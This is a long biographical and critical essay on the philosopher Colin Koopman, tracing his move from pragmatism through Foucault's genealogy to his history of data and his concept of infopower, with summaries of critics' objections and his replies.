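# Colin Koopman: From Pragmatism and Foucault to the Philosophy of Data

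## Education and academic career

Colin Koopman is a professor of philosophy at the University of Oregon who writes about data and political power. He began as a scholar of pragmatism, the American philosophical tradition of William James, John Dewey and, later, Richard Rorty, which judges ideas by their practical effects. After his doctorate he took up the work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault and adopted a second method, genealogy. Foucault had adapted this method from Friedrich Nietzsche as a way of writing history that shows how something people now take for granted came together. He used it to describe two forms of modern power, discipline and biopower. Discipline trains individual bodies through drill, timetables and examinations in places like schools, barracks and prisons. Biopower manages whole populations through such things as their birth rates and health.

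Koopman traces the history of data to well before the computer. The University of Oregon's *Colin Koopman* page describes research on "century-old paper database technologies" alongside artificial intelligence, and his 2019 book *How We Became Our Data* goes back to the identification papers, personality tests and property appraisals of the 1910s to 1930s. A genealogist can ask how people came to depend on such records, and a pragmatist can ask what would improve matters. Both questions also apply to AI, which works on recorded data too.

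On its news site, the University of Oregon presents Koopman as an expert on artificial intelligence, data science, surveillance and privacy. The page is publicity, but its long list of press appearances supports the description. The list runs from a *New York Times* essay of January 2014 to a September 2025 item for KLCC, the public radio station in Eugene, on whether students who use AI are cheating or learning.

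### Training in pragmatism

Koopman studied liberal arts at The Evergreen State College, a small public college in Olympia, Washington, from 1995 to 1998, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023). The University of Oregon's *Profile*, an alumni-magazine piece, dates the degree to 1997. He then spent a year at Leeds University in England on a scholarship for overseas students and wrote a master's thesis called "Pragmatism and Truth". His earlier *Curriculum Vitae* (2017) adds that he received the degree with honors.

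In 2002 Koopman started a Ph.D. at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, and he finished it in 2006 with a dissertation, "Requiem for the Politics of Certainty: Pragmatism, Democracy, and Hope". His CV doesn't list a supervisor. Barry Allen, who spent most of his career at McMaster, is a plausible influence. Leiter Reports' *In Memoriam* (2025) describes him as one of Rorty's best-known students. Koopman thanked Allen and the philosopher G. B. Madison for comments on a 2006 article, and reviewed Allen's book *Knowledge and Civilization* the same year. This shows that Koopman and Allen read each other's work, but it doesn't establish that Allen directed the thesis.

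Two articles from the doctoral years best explain the dissertation's title, although neither is presented as a chapter. In the closer match, *Pragmatism as a Philosophy of Hope* (2006), Koopman offers hope as the successor to philosophy's long search for certainty. The central idea is meliorism, the belief that people can make the world better by their own effort. Koopman bases it on two other ideas. Pluralism holds that reality is many-sided and unfinished, so things could always be otherwise. Humanism holds that human beings help determine how things turn out. If both are right, better futures are possible and often depend on us. On this view, optimists and pessimists both wrongly assume that progress or decline will happen whatever anyone does.

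Koopman then turns to James's view that an idea becomes true in the course of events, by working. He concludes that our own efforts set us free, whereas many philosophers have thought that we are freed by possessing a truth that exists outside us. Critics have long complained that pragmatism neglects the facts our ideas are supposed to be true of. Koopman answers, with James, that we experience facts as resistance or assistance to what we are trying to do, and that talk of reality has no further practical stakes. This reply is quick and unlikely to persuade anyone who wants to know why the world resists some ideas and not others.

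Judith Green, another scholar of pragmatism, raised a harder problem. She pointed out to Koopman that Rorty wanted hope to replace truth, whereas James and Dewey wanted to rebuild truth with the help of hope. Koopman conceded a difference of emphasis, but he thought Rorty rejected truth only as an absolute foundation for knowledge, which the earlier pragmatists had also given up. The disagreement matters because the article sets out to show that Ralph Waldo Emerson, James, Dewey and Rorty belong to one tradition. It leaves out Charles Sanders Peirce because, for him, truth depends on something beyond human beings. Readers who regard Peirce as the founder of pragmatism may object to a definition that excludes him.

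Koopman's *William James's Politics of Personal Freedom* (2005) takes up democracy, the other main term in the dissertation's title. Koopman argued that Rorty and other recent pragmatists had come to treat democracy as purely social, with the aim of widening consensus. James, by contrast, hated what he called "bigness" and thought that large organizations tend to make people passive, even when their purpose is to protect freedom. But Koopman did not see James as a simple individualist, since James also thought that a community stagnates without the impulses of individuals and that those impulses die without the community's sympathy. On this reading, freedom is something people practice both together and separately, and others cannot give it to them.

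Koopman writes that James's target was the "disciplinary constitution of socialized individuals", meaning that big institutions shape the people inside them as well as pressing on them from outside. The vocabulary sounds like Foucault's, though Koopman didn't publish anything with Foucault's name in the title until two years later.

The paper on freedom won the Mellow Prize from the Society for the Advancement of American Philosophy in March 2005, and the one on hope won the society's Blau Prize in March 2006. In December 2008, the American Philosophical Association gave Koopman its William James Prize for "Statism, Pluralism, and Global Justice". As a doctoral student, Koopman spent the first half of 2005 as a policy intern in San Francisco, researching and writing a report on food, hunger and obesity, and that May also went through Rorty's papers as an archival assistant to the sociologist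 Neil Gross.

### Santa Cruz and the arrival of Foucault

Koopman moved to the University of California, Santa Cruz in 2006 on a two-year postdoctoral fellowship from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. He stayed a third year as a lecturer in philosophy and a research associate at the university's Center for Cultural Studies. His publications dealt mostly with pragmatists and democratic theory until 2007, when he published a review essay on five recent books by or about readers of Foucault. From then on he worked on Foucault alongside his earlier subjects.

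In January 2007 Koopman founded Foucault Across the Disciplines, a research group that brought together people who used Foucault in different fields. It ran until June 2009 with money from the Center for Cultural Studies. The group held a conference in March 2008, two years after Koopman's doctorate, with speakers including the philosophers Ian Hacking and Amy Allen, the anthropologist Paul Rabinow, and the historians Martin Jay and Hayden White. A second conference, in January 2009, covered the philosophy and anthropology of emerging sciences. In October 2011 the journal *History of the Human Sciences* published an issue that Koopman edited under the group's name.

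The mix of fields matters for Koopman's later work. Hacking and Rabinow had applied Foucault's methods to new material, and Koopman would do the same with data. Someone who learns Foucault only from other philosophers may well end up arguing about what Foucault meant instead. Koopman's first book, *Pragmatism as Transition*, came out in 2009, and he spent that summer at the School of Information at Berkeley before leaving for Oregon.

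### Teaching and posts at Oregon

Koopman joined the University of Oregon as a visiting assistant professor in 2009 and took a permanent post there as assistant professor in 2010. He became an associate professor in 2014, the year after his second book, *Genealogy as Critique*, came out, and a full professor in 2020, the year after his third. He headed the philosophy department from 2020 to 2023.

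Koopman began teaching about data early, using two internal teaching awards in 2011–12 to develop an introductory course called "Internet, Society, and Philosophy", which covers privacy, identity and intellectual property online. According to the University of Oregon's profile, students arrived with Facebook and Pinterest pages but had often given little thought to how they presented themselves there. Another course, a first-year seminar on justice, took 20 students to a hearing of the Oregon Supreme Court in Salem, where two of the justices spent more than half an hour of their recess answering questions. In 2013 the university gave Koopman its Ersted Award for Distinguished Teaching. He has been the department's pre-law adviser since 2012.

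By the end of 2023, Koopman had been the main adviser on four doctoral dissertations and co-adviser on a fifth. Two of the students, Bonnie Sheehey and Paul Showler, went on to tenure-track jobs in philosophy. Both had worked with him in the research group he started when he arrived in Oregon.

### Building programs

In the 2005 article, Koopman sided with James against big institutions and argued that politics should properly be concerned with ethical practice more than with crafting institutions. Koopman has nevertheless done a fair amount of institution-building at a large public university, much of it related to how the university handles data and teaches about it.

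The longest-running of these jobs is his work on the New Media and Culture certificate for graduate students. Koopman joined its advisory board in 2015 and became director in 2017. He has taught its core course, on the theories, histories and cultures of new media. His CV of December 2023 lists the directorship as ending that year, but the University of Oregon's directory for winter 2026 lists him as director, so he has evidently taken it up again. The department's *Philosophy Faculty* page gives the same titles and lists him as teaching the graduate seminar on pedagogy. He is no longer department head, though older biographies may still describe him that way.

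Koopman led the proposal for the ethics minor in 2014–15, directed the minor in its first year and again from 2017 to 2020, and raised money with his colleague Nicolae Morar to bring in three visiting speakers for the launch. In 2018–19 he chaired the search committee for an assistant professor of data ethics. This may have been his most consequential committee work for the department, since a tenure-track post commits it to a subject for far longer than a lecture series does. He later sat on a similar search committee in the School of Journalism and Communication, for a specialist in the ethics of digital platforms.

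Outside the department, Koopman represented the humanities in the university senate for most of the period from 2014 to 2021. He was the senate's lead facilitator for proposed IT security policies in 2015–16, and he represented the senate on the committee that governs information security from 2018 to 2020. Bodies like these deal with procedural questions about who controls records and on what terms, which his books treat as political questions.

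He also served on the committee that drew up a vision for Oregon's data science initiative in 2017–18 and on the initiative's academic leadership team in 2019–20. The initiative then funded a project on responsible data science that he ran with colleagues at Oregon and at Oregon Health & Science University, including the neurologist and ethicist Eran Klein. The project held three workshops in 2021–22, on algorithmic bias, data equality and data privacy.

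### The Critical Genealogies groups

Two research groups with similar names have done most to spread the method. The Critical Genealogies Collaboratory, which Koopman founded at Oregon in 2009, is a local group whose members write together, which is uncommon in philosophy. It has published two articles under its own name. The 2018 article, by Koopman and five others at Oregon, is about how the American birth certificate took its standard form. The 2022 article, by five authors, is about medical records technology. Several of the co-authors were graduate students at the time, and they came from media studies and education as well as philosophy. This kind of historical work requires a lot of reading in archives, and a group can cover more of it than one person can.

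The Critical Genealogies Workshop connects scholars at different universities. Koopman directs it with Verena Erlenbusch-Anderson, a philosopher at Syracuse University who has written a genealogy of terrorism. It first met in Denver in 2016 and has since met every two or three years, in Salt Lake City, Eugene and Richmond, Virginia, with a fifth meeting planned for Syracuse in April 2024. Participants present unfinished research. Since 2020, the two directors and Sheehey have also edited a continuing collection for the open-access journal *Genealogy+Critique*. Koopman had a similar arrangement at Santa Cruz for two years. The Oregon groups have lasted much longer and have let younger scholars learn genealogy by doing it.

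The university has steadily supported Koopman's research, including through two year-long fellowships between 2013 and 2015 for a project he called "Infopolitics". The largest outside award of his Oregon years was a twelve-month fellowship from the National Endowment for the Humanities in 2024. It funded the research behind *Data Equals*, which the University of Chicago Press published in September 2025. He turned down an Oregon teaching professorship for 2024–25 to accept the fellowship. The professorship would have paid for a substantial redesign of "Internet, Society, and Philosophy".

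## The two early books on pragmatism and Foucault

Koopman's first two books are about method. In *Pragmatism as Transition* (2009) he tries to renew pragmatism and ends by turning to Foucault. In *Genealogy as Critique* (2013) he explains Foucault's way of doing history and ends by turning back to pragmatism. *Genealogical Pragmatism* (Koopman, 2011) gives a short version of both and names the combination. A genealogist first finds out how a practice became a problem, which Koopman, following Foucault, calls problematization. A pragmatist then works to improve the situation, which Dewey called reconstruction.

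### Experience, language and transition

The first book starts from a disagreement among pragmatists. The classical pragmatists, Peirce, James and Dewey, built their philosophy around experience, while the neopragmatists, Rorty, Hilary Putnam and Robert Brandom, built theirs around language. The neopragmatists distrusted experience largely because of the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who attacked what he called the myth of the given. This is the idea that some experiences require no concepts and yet can serve as evidence for what we believe. A baby can feel warm without knowing what warmth is, but the feeling gives the baby no reason to believe that the heating is on. If experiences could be evidence without concepts, all other knowledge could rest on them as a foundation, but pragmatists of both generations deny that knowledge needs a foundation.

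Koopman thinks both sides went wrong. James and Dewey relied so heavily on experience that they brought back the given. The neopragmatists avoided that mistake, but language is not enough to explain how people come to know things, treat each other or run their politics. Rorty held that a claim is right when it is the right thing to say within one's own community, which critics have long called relativism.

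Koopman proposes to focus on how people get from one situation to the next, rather than on experience or language. He calls this transitionalism. In a review of *Pragmatism as Transition*, Erin Tarver (2014) quotes its main claim, that thought, critique and inquiry "take place in time and through history." Koopman had already sketched the idea in the article on hope, where he borrows James's description of truth as "a go-between, a smoother-over of transitions", which fits new facts to old opinions with as little disruption as possible. People improve what they have inherited by accepting and criticizing it at the same time, as when a court extends an old right to a new kind of case.

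Transitionalism by itself is neutral between growth and decay. Koopman takes the missing standard from meliorism, the hopefulness he had earlier found in James. "Meliorism is successful transitionalism," he writes. David Hildebrand and Gregory Pappas, in a 2010 review of *Pragmatism as Transition*, complain that the book elsewhere treats the two as the same thing, and it does use the terms inconsistently. The word "successful" is a more serious difficulty, because hope can keep people working at a change without helping them judge which changes are improvements.

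The middle chapters apply the idea to knowledge, ethics and politics. In another review of *Pragmatism as Transition*, Corey McCall (2010) explains that Koopman takes from the philosopher Stanley Cavell the view that moral life is an open-ended effort to become better. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, and Kantians, who judge them by duty, each capture part of this effort, so neither side has to prove the other wrong. In politics, Koopman agrees with conservatives that change has to start from existing realities, but he rejects their conclusion that people should attempt little change.

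Foucault comes in only in the last fifteen pages, where Koopman argues that Dewey says a great deal about solving problems and almost nothing about where they come from. In the 2011 article Koopman quotes Dewey's remark that an unsettled situation "comes into existence from existential causes", and points out that this explains almost nothing. Dewey did write some history. Part of *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) traces modern democracy to many separate movements, none of which had democratic aims. But Dewey mostly sketched the doctrines of famous thinkers, whereas Foucault studied what people did in prisons and asylums, and Koopman thinks Dewey was too impatient to get to the remedy. The weakness matters most where nobody has noticed a problem, because people can harm others, or themselves, for years without realizing it.

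McCall found this use of Foucault unsatisfying because it makes him a supplement to Dewey, and doubted that Foucault was a meliorist in any useful sense. Koopman's second book discusses Foucault much more fully.

### Was there an impasse?

Hildebrand and Pappas also made the most damaging objection to the first book. They argue that Dewey used "experience" for the starting point of inquiry, the life a person is already leading among other people and things, and never as a foundation for knowledge. He wrote that experience comes to us "already overlaid and saturated" with the thinking of past generations, so it is not a raw given. In their view, the real difference between the two generations is that the classical pragmatists begin from practice and the neopragmatists begin from a theory. In that case the impasse between experience and language doesn't exist, and transitionalism is "a solution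 in search of a problem". They add that Koopman never quite accuses Dewey of foundationalism. He writes that Dewey "risks" it or shows "tendencies" toward it, and then treats this as reason enough to move on.

In *Conduct Pragmatism*, Koopman (2014) replies with passages from Dewey. In a 1930 essay, Dewey wrote that every situation has an underlying quality that "regulates" what is relevant in it, and that this quality is "felt rather than thought". Koopman argues that together these claims amount to what Sellars attacked, something that involves no concepts but still has authority over our thinking. He also quotes Pappas, who called the felt situation "the ultimate source of guidance in moral life" in a 2008 book.

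The quotations show that Dewey thought feeling guides inquiry, but guiding an inquiry is different from justifying its result. A doctor may order tests because she feels that something is wrong with a patient, but it is the tests that support the diagnosis. Sellars's argument only rules out using feelings as justification, and most of the passages Koopman quotes don't require that. *Experience and Nature* (1925) supports Koopman better, because there Dewey makes crude experience the test of ideas. As Koopman notes, though, Dewey gave that role to operations, meaning things we do, four years later. On this evidence, Koopman is right that Dewey sometimes wrote like a foundationalist, but Hildebrand and Pappas are right that he wasn't one.

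In 2014, Koopman draws a milder conclusion than he does in the book, saying that his criticism calls for a change of priorities but doesn't refute classical pragmatism. He agrees with Hildebrand and Pappas that philosophy should start from practice, but he describes that starting point as conduct, meaning action, habit and will, and finds it in what James wrote before 1897. On this view, experience counts as evidence wherever a practice treats it as such. When people report colors, for instance, they accept what each person sees, but that implies nothing about evidence in general.

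This also means giving up Koopman's own attempt, in *Language is a Form of Experience* (2007), to reconcile the two camps by treating experience as a field that unfolds in time. By 2014 he counted that article among the returns to experience that pragmatism could do without. He was equally critical of the neopragmatists. Brandom explains norms by the commitments and entitlements that speakers take on when they assert something. Koopman objects that these are already norms, so Brandom assumes what he set out to explain.

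All this answers Hildebrand and Pappas. But if they can keep their practical starting point, the remaining dispute is largely over how best to describe it, and it is hard to see why pragmatism needs a third wave to settle that. *Transition, Action, & Education* (2019), which Koopman wrote with Darren Garside, nevertheless presents the tradition as moving from experience through language to conduct. Koopman responds to Hildebrand and Pappas by name in the 2014 article. "Being Pragmatist about Pragmatism" (2017), which he wrote for a symposium on the paperback edition, replies to three other critics: Stéphane Madelrieux, Alexander Livingston and Brad Stone.

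Koopman's point about the origin of problems holds up better. Hildebrand and Pappas dismiss it in a footnote, arguing that situations trouble us, we then inquire into them, and a theory of inquiry doesn't have to specify in advance where the trouble comes from. But this doesn't cover the troubles people don't feel, which are the ones Koopman is worried about. A pragmatist needs some way of bringing those to light, whatever Dewey meant by experience.

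### Genealogy without a verdict

*Genealogy as Critique* presents Foucault's genealogy as a way of doing this. Koopman contrasts Foucault with Nietzsche and the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who also wrote genealogies. Nietzsche traced Christian morality to the resentment of the weak to make readers think less of it. Williams defended truthfulness with a story about why any human community would need its members to be accurate and sincere. On Koopman's reading, Foucault wanted to show how things like punishment and sexuality became persistent worries for modern people, and he left open whether modern ways of handling them are good or bad.

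In a 2013 review of *Genealogy as Critique*, Amy Allen explains that the word "problematization" has two meanings in the book. It refers both to the genealogist's work of raising questions about a practice that people had taken for granted and to the set of difficulties, with its own history, that the genealogist finds.

Koopman relies heavily on a 1983 interview in which Foucault said that his point was "not that everything is bad, but that everything is dangerous". The distinction is supposed to protect genealogy from the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging something by its origin. A tax introduced to pay for an unjust war, for example, may still be a good tax. Nietzsche and Williams are open to this objection because they use an account of origins to settle what something is worth. If Foucault draws no such conclusion, he can't commit the fallacy.

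Genealogy is usually said to show that what we took to be inevitable could have been otherwise. Koopman agrees, but thinks a genealogy also shows how the thing came together, which anyone who wants to change it needs to know. A prison reformer gains little from learning that prisons are a historical accident, but can use knowledge of which ideas made imprisonment seem the rational way to punish people, because those are the ideas to re-examine.

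But genealogy can't supply the replacement. In his last years Foucault looked for better ways to live, partly by studying ancient practices of self-creation and frank speech, but Koopman finds the results too limited for society-wide problems. As Robert Gehl (2014) summarizes the argument, Foucault shows how arrangements such as discipline became stable but gives little guidance on how to transform them. For that guidance, Koopman turns to Dewey and to Jürgen Habermas, the German critical theorist, who holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in open discussion.

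Foucault and Habermas are hard to combine, since Foucault treated norms as products of history and Habermas defends universal ones. Koopman answers that contingency and universality are different kinds of property, so a norm can have both. A contingent norm is one that didn't have to exist, and a universal norm is one that applies to everyone. Allen thinks this is an important insight, but points out that Habermas also claims that some rules of argument are necessary, so combining the two would change Habermas's theory more than Koopman admits.

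### The 2014 symposium

In October 2014 the journal *Foucault Studies* published three responses to the book, with a reply from Koopman. The strongest criticism again came from Allen. *The Normative and the Transcendental* (Allen 2014) argues that calling a practice dangerous already judges it, because "dangerous" means likely to lead to something bad. Allen observes that traffic is also a problem of modern life, but Foucault didn't write about it. He chose madness, crime and sexuality because he thought something was wrong with the way modern societies understand them. Knowing that a practice can be changed, and even how to change it, doesn't give anyone a reason to do so.

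Koopman (2014), in *Genealogy, Methodology, & Normativity beyond Transcendentality*, replies that some practices are "abnormative", meaning that no verdict for or against them is available. Sexuality is his main example. It leads to much good and much bad, so it makes no sense to denounce or celebrate it as a whole. Discipline is similar, and he remarks that only someone who has never been around a child would dismiss it as bad. But he thinks we should denounce fascism, colonialism and patriarchy, because we can see only the bad in them.

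This helps less than Koopman supposes. Someone who says that sexuality leads to both good and bad has made two value judgments. Ambivalence doesn't explain Foucault's choices either, since traffic is both useful and deadly and fits the description just as well. But Koopman could concede all this and would only have to drop the claim that genealogy stays outside questions of value altogether. A genealogist who chooses a practice because of the harm it does can still avoid the genetic fallacy by refusing to judge the practice's overall worth from its origins.

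Kevin Olson (2014), in *Genealogy, Cryptonormativity, Interpretation*, doubts that Foucault needs to be paired with another thinker. *Discipline and Punish* opens with a gruesome public execution, followed by a dull set of rules for prisoners. The contrast suggests that the rules have horrors of their own, though Foucault doesn't argue the point. Olson calls this "cryptonormative", a word that Habermas had used as a criticism, but he means it as praise. Koopman answers that a book affects different readers in different ways, so someone should state a norm explicitly when it matters enough.

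Eduardo Mendieta (2014), in *On Left Kantianism*, calls the book "critical theory at its best". He also suggests that Foucault was interested in how new norms grow out of the failure of old ones. Koopman doesn't think this fits sexuality, which currently has no settled order that could fail.

Koopman mostly accepted another of Olson's points, that philosophers should practice genealogy and not just interpret Foucault. He admitted that he too tended to stop at interpretation, but defended his book as preparation for genealogical work. In a note, he mentioned that he was in the early stages of a history of the "infopolitical" present.

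### Concepts and methods

By then Koopman had considered what such a history should take from Foucault. In "Putting Foucault to Work" (2013), he and the anthropologist Tomas Matza distinguish Foucault's concepts from his analytics, or methods. Foucault developed concepts such as discipline and biopower for the particular material he was studying, but researchers can use his methods, such as genealogy and problematization, on other material. A researcher who applies the concept of biopower to a new case assumes that it resembles the old ones, while one who uses Foucault's methods has to investigate whether it does and may need a new concept.

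Koopman's *Publications* page pairs this article with one from 2015 on two philosophers who used Foucault differently, Giorgio Agamben and Ian Hacking. Agamben took the concept of biopower, which Foucault had used for modern societies, and extended it back to the ancient world. Hacking used Foucault's method to write histories of probability and statistics. In his work on data, Koopman follows Hacking and arrives at his own concept, infopower. Method and concept are not entirely separate, though. Olson notes that Foucault's preoccupation with power could lead him to prejudge what he would find, and anyone who learns genealogy from Foucault may pick up the same habit.

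Mathieu Queloz and others have meanwhile developed Williams's kind of genealogy into what they call pragmatic genealogy. They imagine a simple community with a few basic needs, ask what a concept such as truth or knowledge would do for its members, and then bring in actual history. Koopman prefers to leave out the imagined community. His recent paper in *Mind*, "Genealogy, Empirical History, and Functional Teleology", adds the subject of function to the debate, as its title indicates. Functional teleology means explaining a practice by the purpose it serves. In 2013 Koopman objected that a genealogy can't justify a practice, as Williams wanted it to. Appealing to function also raises the question of whether the genealogy correctly explains why the practice exists. An office form may be useful today for reasons unrelated to why the office first printed it, and finding that out requires looking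 at the office's records.

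## The turn to data and How We Became Our Data

Koopman went through that kind of record himself for *How We Became Our Data* (2019). The book is a genealogy of what he calls the informational person, someone who lives partly through data. He had been working toward the subject for more than ten years, starting with questions about privacy.

### From privacy to infopolitics

The earliest relevant item on Koopman's CV is a short magazine article from August 2007 on the future of the public-private distinction. He then gave talks on online privacy and publicity in 2007 and 2008, and one in April 2009 on using Dewey to understand the internet. That summer at Berkeley he worked with Deirdre Mulligan, a specialist in privacy law. The two presented a paper on theories of privacy in 2010, and in December 2016 they published "Privacy Is an Essentially Contested Concept" with Nick Doty, also of Berkeley.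 Philosophers call a concept "essentially contested" when people never stop disagreeing about its correct definition, as with art or democracy.

The word "infopolitics" first appears on Koopman's CV in the title of a talk at the University of Washington in February 2012, and "infopower" in the title of another talk that December. The two Oregon fellowships for the "Infopolitics" project followed, starting in 2013.

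In a 2019 interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, Koopman explained his interest in data. He had a Commodore computer as a child, spent his teens on early online message boards and took his first adult job at a San Francisco dot-com, where he worked on categories for web content. He said no single event led him to the book, though Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance "set a loud bell ringing". The leaks began in June 2013, more than a year after his first talk on infopolitics, which fits this account. Koopman was struck that people were dismayed by the disclosures, then felt helpless, and then lost interest. He thought they still cared about the harm but had no concepts for describing it.

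He had already made this diagnosis in "The Age of 'Infopolitics'", an essay in *The New York Times* in January 2014. He opened by writing that everyone understands what is wrong with taking away freedom of assembly, but that we lack an "intellectual framework" for the injustices of an information society. He urged readers to think of themselves as bits and bytes, even if they disliked the idea, because otherwise "we leave it to others to do it for us."

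### The standard birth certificate

The book contains three histories. According to the table of contents in Foucault News (2019), they cover identity documents from 1913 to 1937, psychological traits from 1917 to 1937 and racialized credit from 1923 to 1937. Koopman titles the chapters "Inputs", "Processes" and "Outputs", so each also stands for a stage in handling data.

The main example of an input is the birth certificate. As Koopman, Sheehey and colleagues (2018) recount in *Standard Forms of Power*, the federal Census Office introduced a standard certificate in 1900. In 1903 its permanent successor, the Census Bureau, drew up a model law for the states with the American Public Health Association and groups of doctors, statisticians and lawyers. The first certificate asked for 33 pieces of information. A doctor or midwife filed it for the child, who had no say in the answers.

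The field for the full name was meant for a child with one fixed name, made up of a given name and a family name. Not everyone had one at the time, as Koopman (2019) points out in *Information before information theory*, and changing a registered name now takes a legal procedure. The field for sex allowed only certain answers, and an adult chose one for the child at birth. Another field recorded whether the child was legitimate, which could matter later in an inheritance dispute. The form also included the parents' occupations and their "color" or "race" (officials and reformers debated which word to use). These details about the parents became part of the child's permanent record. The place of birth helped prove citizenship. The date of birth probably had the most uses, because schools, employers, the army and pension offices all needed to know people's ages.

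The doctor or midwife had to take the form to a local registrar in person. The registrar checked the forms and sent the originals to the state every month, with a statement that no other births had occurred. Districts were supposed to be small enough for the registrar to know whether this was true. The forms provided both a legal record of each person and statistics on births and infant deaths.

For years many births went unrecorded. Officials heard about deaths because a burial required a permit, but they had no similar check on births. As late as 1915, only ten states registered at least 90 percent of births. The federal Children's Bureau, under Julia Lathrop, set out to measure how many were missed. Volunteers from women's clubs filled in blank certificates for babies in their neighborhoods and compared them with the registrar's files. By 1915 they had recorded 12,865 babies in 24 states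 and found that 3,415 of them, more than a quarter, were unregistered. The Census Bureau took over the test in 1917 and used a 90 percent standard to decide which states had adequate registration. By 1933 all 48 states had met it.

In a 1920 poster, the American Child Health Association told cities that the quickest way to reduce their recorded infant mortality was to register every birth. This was true because a city that counts its dead infants but misses many live births will record a higher infant death rate than it really has. The association added that a baby's citizenship and right to work or inherit property might also depend on registration.

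Koopman and colleagues use the poster to illustrate what Foucault called an exchanger, something that connects two practices and changes both while leaving them distinct. The certificate connected public health, a matter of biopower, with the law, which belongs to what Foucault called sovereign power, the power to permit and forbid. Registration made infant mortality figures reliable, and it made child labor laws workable because ordinary workers could increasingly prove their age. The article explains this with Foucault's own concepts, but in the book Koopman argues that the certificate also exercised a kind of power Foucault had not described.

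### Personality tests and property appraisals

The personality chapter starts in 1917, when the psychologist Robert Woodworth began work on a yes-or-no questionnaire for screening American soldiers. The idea of personality was older. Leonard D'Cruz (2019), in *Colin Koopman, How We Became Our Data*, explains that Koopman traces it from French research on mental abnormality to William James, who introduced it to American psychology, and then to the psychologists who tried to measure it objectively. They turned personality into a set of traits, asked people questions about themselves and converted the answers into scores, so that institutions could compare large numbers of strangers. In a 2021 symposium on the book in the online forum Syndicate, the philosopher Daniel Smith mentions that Gordon Allport, a leading figure in the field, helped compile a list of 17,953 English words for traits.

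Koopman claims that, in a sense, people did not have personalities before personality tests. Taken literally, that is hard to believe, since some people were shy and others sociable long before anyone tested them. It is more plausible to claim only that the tests gave people standard categories, such as introvert and extrovert, and a score they could treat as a fact about themselves. Koopman notes that many people were eager to get a score.

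Personality measurement was in the news again in March 2018, when journalists reported that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. That same week, Koopman published an essay on Facebook and democracy, "How Democracy Can Survive Big Data", in *The New York Times*. His article *Infopolitics, Biopolitics, Anatomopolitics* (Koopman 2018) cites the firm's combination of Facebook profiles and psychological measurement as an unexpected use of data in the 2016 Republican presidential campaign.

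The chapter on racialized credit is about redlining, the practice of refusing home loans because of the racial makeup of a neighborhood. The real estate industry designed standard appraisal forms that recorded racial composition alongside other facts about a property, making race part of the property's appraised value. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, could then discriminate while claiming to follow objective standards. Koopman describes professionals with clipboards who followed their manuals and denied government-subsidized mortgages to black families while approving them for middle-class white families.

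Koopman calls this "technological racism". Earlier discrimination had depended on seeing a person's race, whereas an official with an appraisal form could discriminate without meeting the applicant. The form made existing prejudice uniform and easy to apply for people who may have thought they were just doing their jobs. Smith goes further and says the chapter shows that the whole structure of infopower is "inevitably racist". One case can't show that, and if it were true, there would be little point in redesigning formats, which is what Koopman wants people to do.

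### Infopower

Infopower is Koopman's term for the power that all three formats exercise. It works through formatting, which means deciding what shape information must take before anyone can collect, store or use it. His standard example is a form with blanks and checkboxes. He calls the effect of formatting "fastening" because the word suggests both tying down and speeding up. An email address ties its owner to a network of obligations and lets them deal with those obligations faster. A birth certificate ties a person to a name and a date, and makes getting a passport much quicker.

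In the 2018 article, Koopman compares infopower with the kinds of power that Foucault described:

| Kind of power | Techniques | What it does | Whom it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infopower | Formats and forms | Fastens | Informational persons |
| Biopower | Demographics, statistics, security | Regulates | Living populations |
| Discipline | Surveillance, examination, drilling | Normalizes | Individual bodies |
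| Sovereign power | Violence, law, command | Forbids and permits | Legal citizens and enslaved subjects |

Discipline and biopower both depend on norms. A sergeant drills soldiers until they march correctly, and a health department tries to bring a high death rate down to a normal one. A form, by contrast, can work even if no answer is treated as better than another. It may offer "male" and "female" as equal options and still leave no way to record anything else.

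Koopman thinks the prison files and population statistics that Foucault wrote about played only a supporting role in the periods Foucault studied. Information became a power in its own right once institutions could expect everyone to have a record. Koopman finds an early vision of this in the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who proposed that everyone should have a unique name tattooed on the wrist. Bentham also designed the panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The panopticon was mainly for prisoners, but the tattoo would work only if the whole nation had one. Nobody adopted the scheme. More than a century later, a 1919 Children's Bureau pamphlet on birth registration opened with "Who are you?", almost the same question Bentham had wanted the tattoo to answer.

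### Why theories of communication miss it

Historians often date the information age to 1948, when Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener published their main works on what people now call information theory. In *Information before information theory*, Koopman argues that both men were really writing about communication. Shannon's problem was how to reproduce a message at a distance, so he needed to measure how much information a message contains. The amount depends on how many messages the sender could have chosen and how likely each one was. It is zero if only one message is possible and one bit if there are two equally likely messages, so the entry for a baby's sex on a form with two options contains about one bit. Shannon's theory explains how to send that entry efficiently, but not why the form asks for the baby's sex or allows two answers.

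Koopman finds the same gap in Habermas's theory of democracy. Habermas tests norms by agreement in open discussion among everyone affected, which requires the free exchange of information. Koopman objects that this test takes the information as given. Habermas can criticize a format that distorts discussion, but the way information is formatted may still harm people who can share it freely. Koopman also considers the reply that all data are communicable by nature because machines must be able to read them. He answers that an abacus stores numbers without communicating them.

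Koopman concludes that a theory of communication cannot address such harms, which is too strong. A rule that appraisers must record the race of a neighborhood is a norm. The black families who lost mortgages because of it would have had good reason to reject it, so Habermas can reject it too. Koopman has a better case if he means that theories like Habermas's direct attention to the wrong place. People can't debate a format until somebody notices that it could have been different, and rules for good debate don't help anyone notice. He had made much the same complaint about Dewey in his first book.

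In *Genealogy as Critique*, Koopman relied on Dewey and Habermas for remedies, but according to D'Cruz, the last chapter of *How We Became Our Data* criticizes both for taking information for granted. It offers little to replace them, and several reviewers noticed that its discussion of remedies is short.

### Reviews and replies

The CV lists 18 reviews of the book, counting the Syndicate symposium, compared with 12 for *Pragmatism as Transition* and 7 for *Genealogy as Critique*. They appeared in journals of history, anthropology and media studies as well as philosophy. Some of the reviewers were close colleagues. Ladelle McWhorter, one of the collaborators from whom Koopman says he learned most, reviewed it for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. In an excerpt on the blog Progressive Geographies (2020), she calls the central arguments "both disturbing and compelling" and emphasizes the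 claim that the informational person is us, meaning that our data help to make us who we are as well as describe us.

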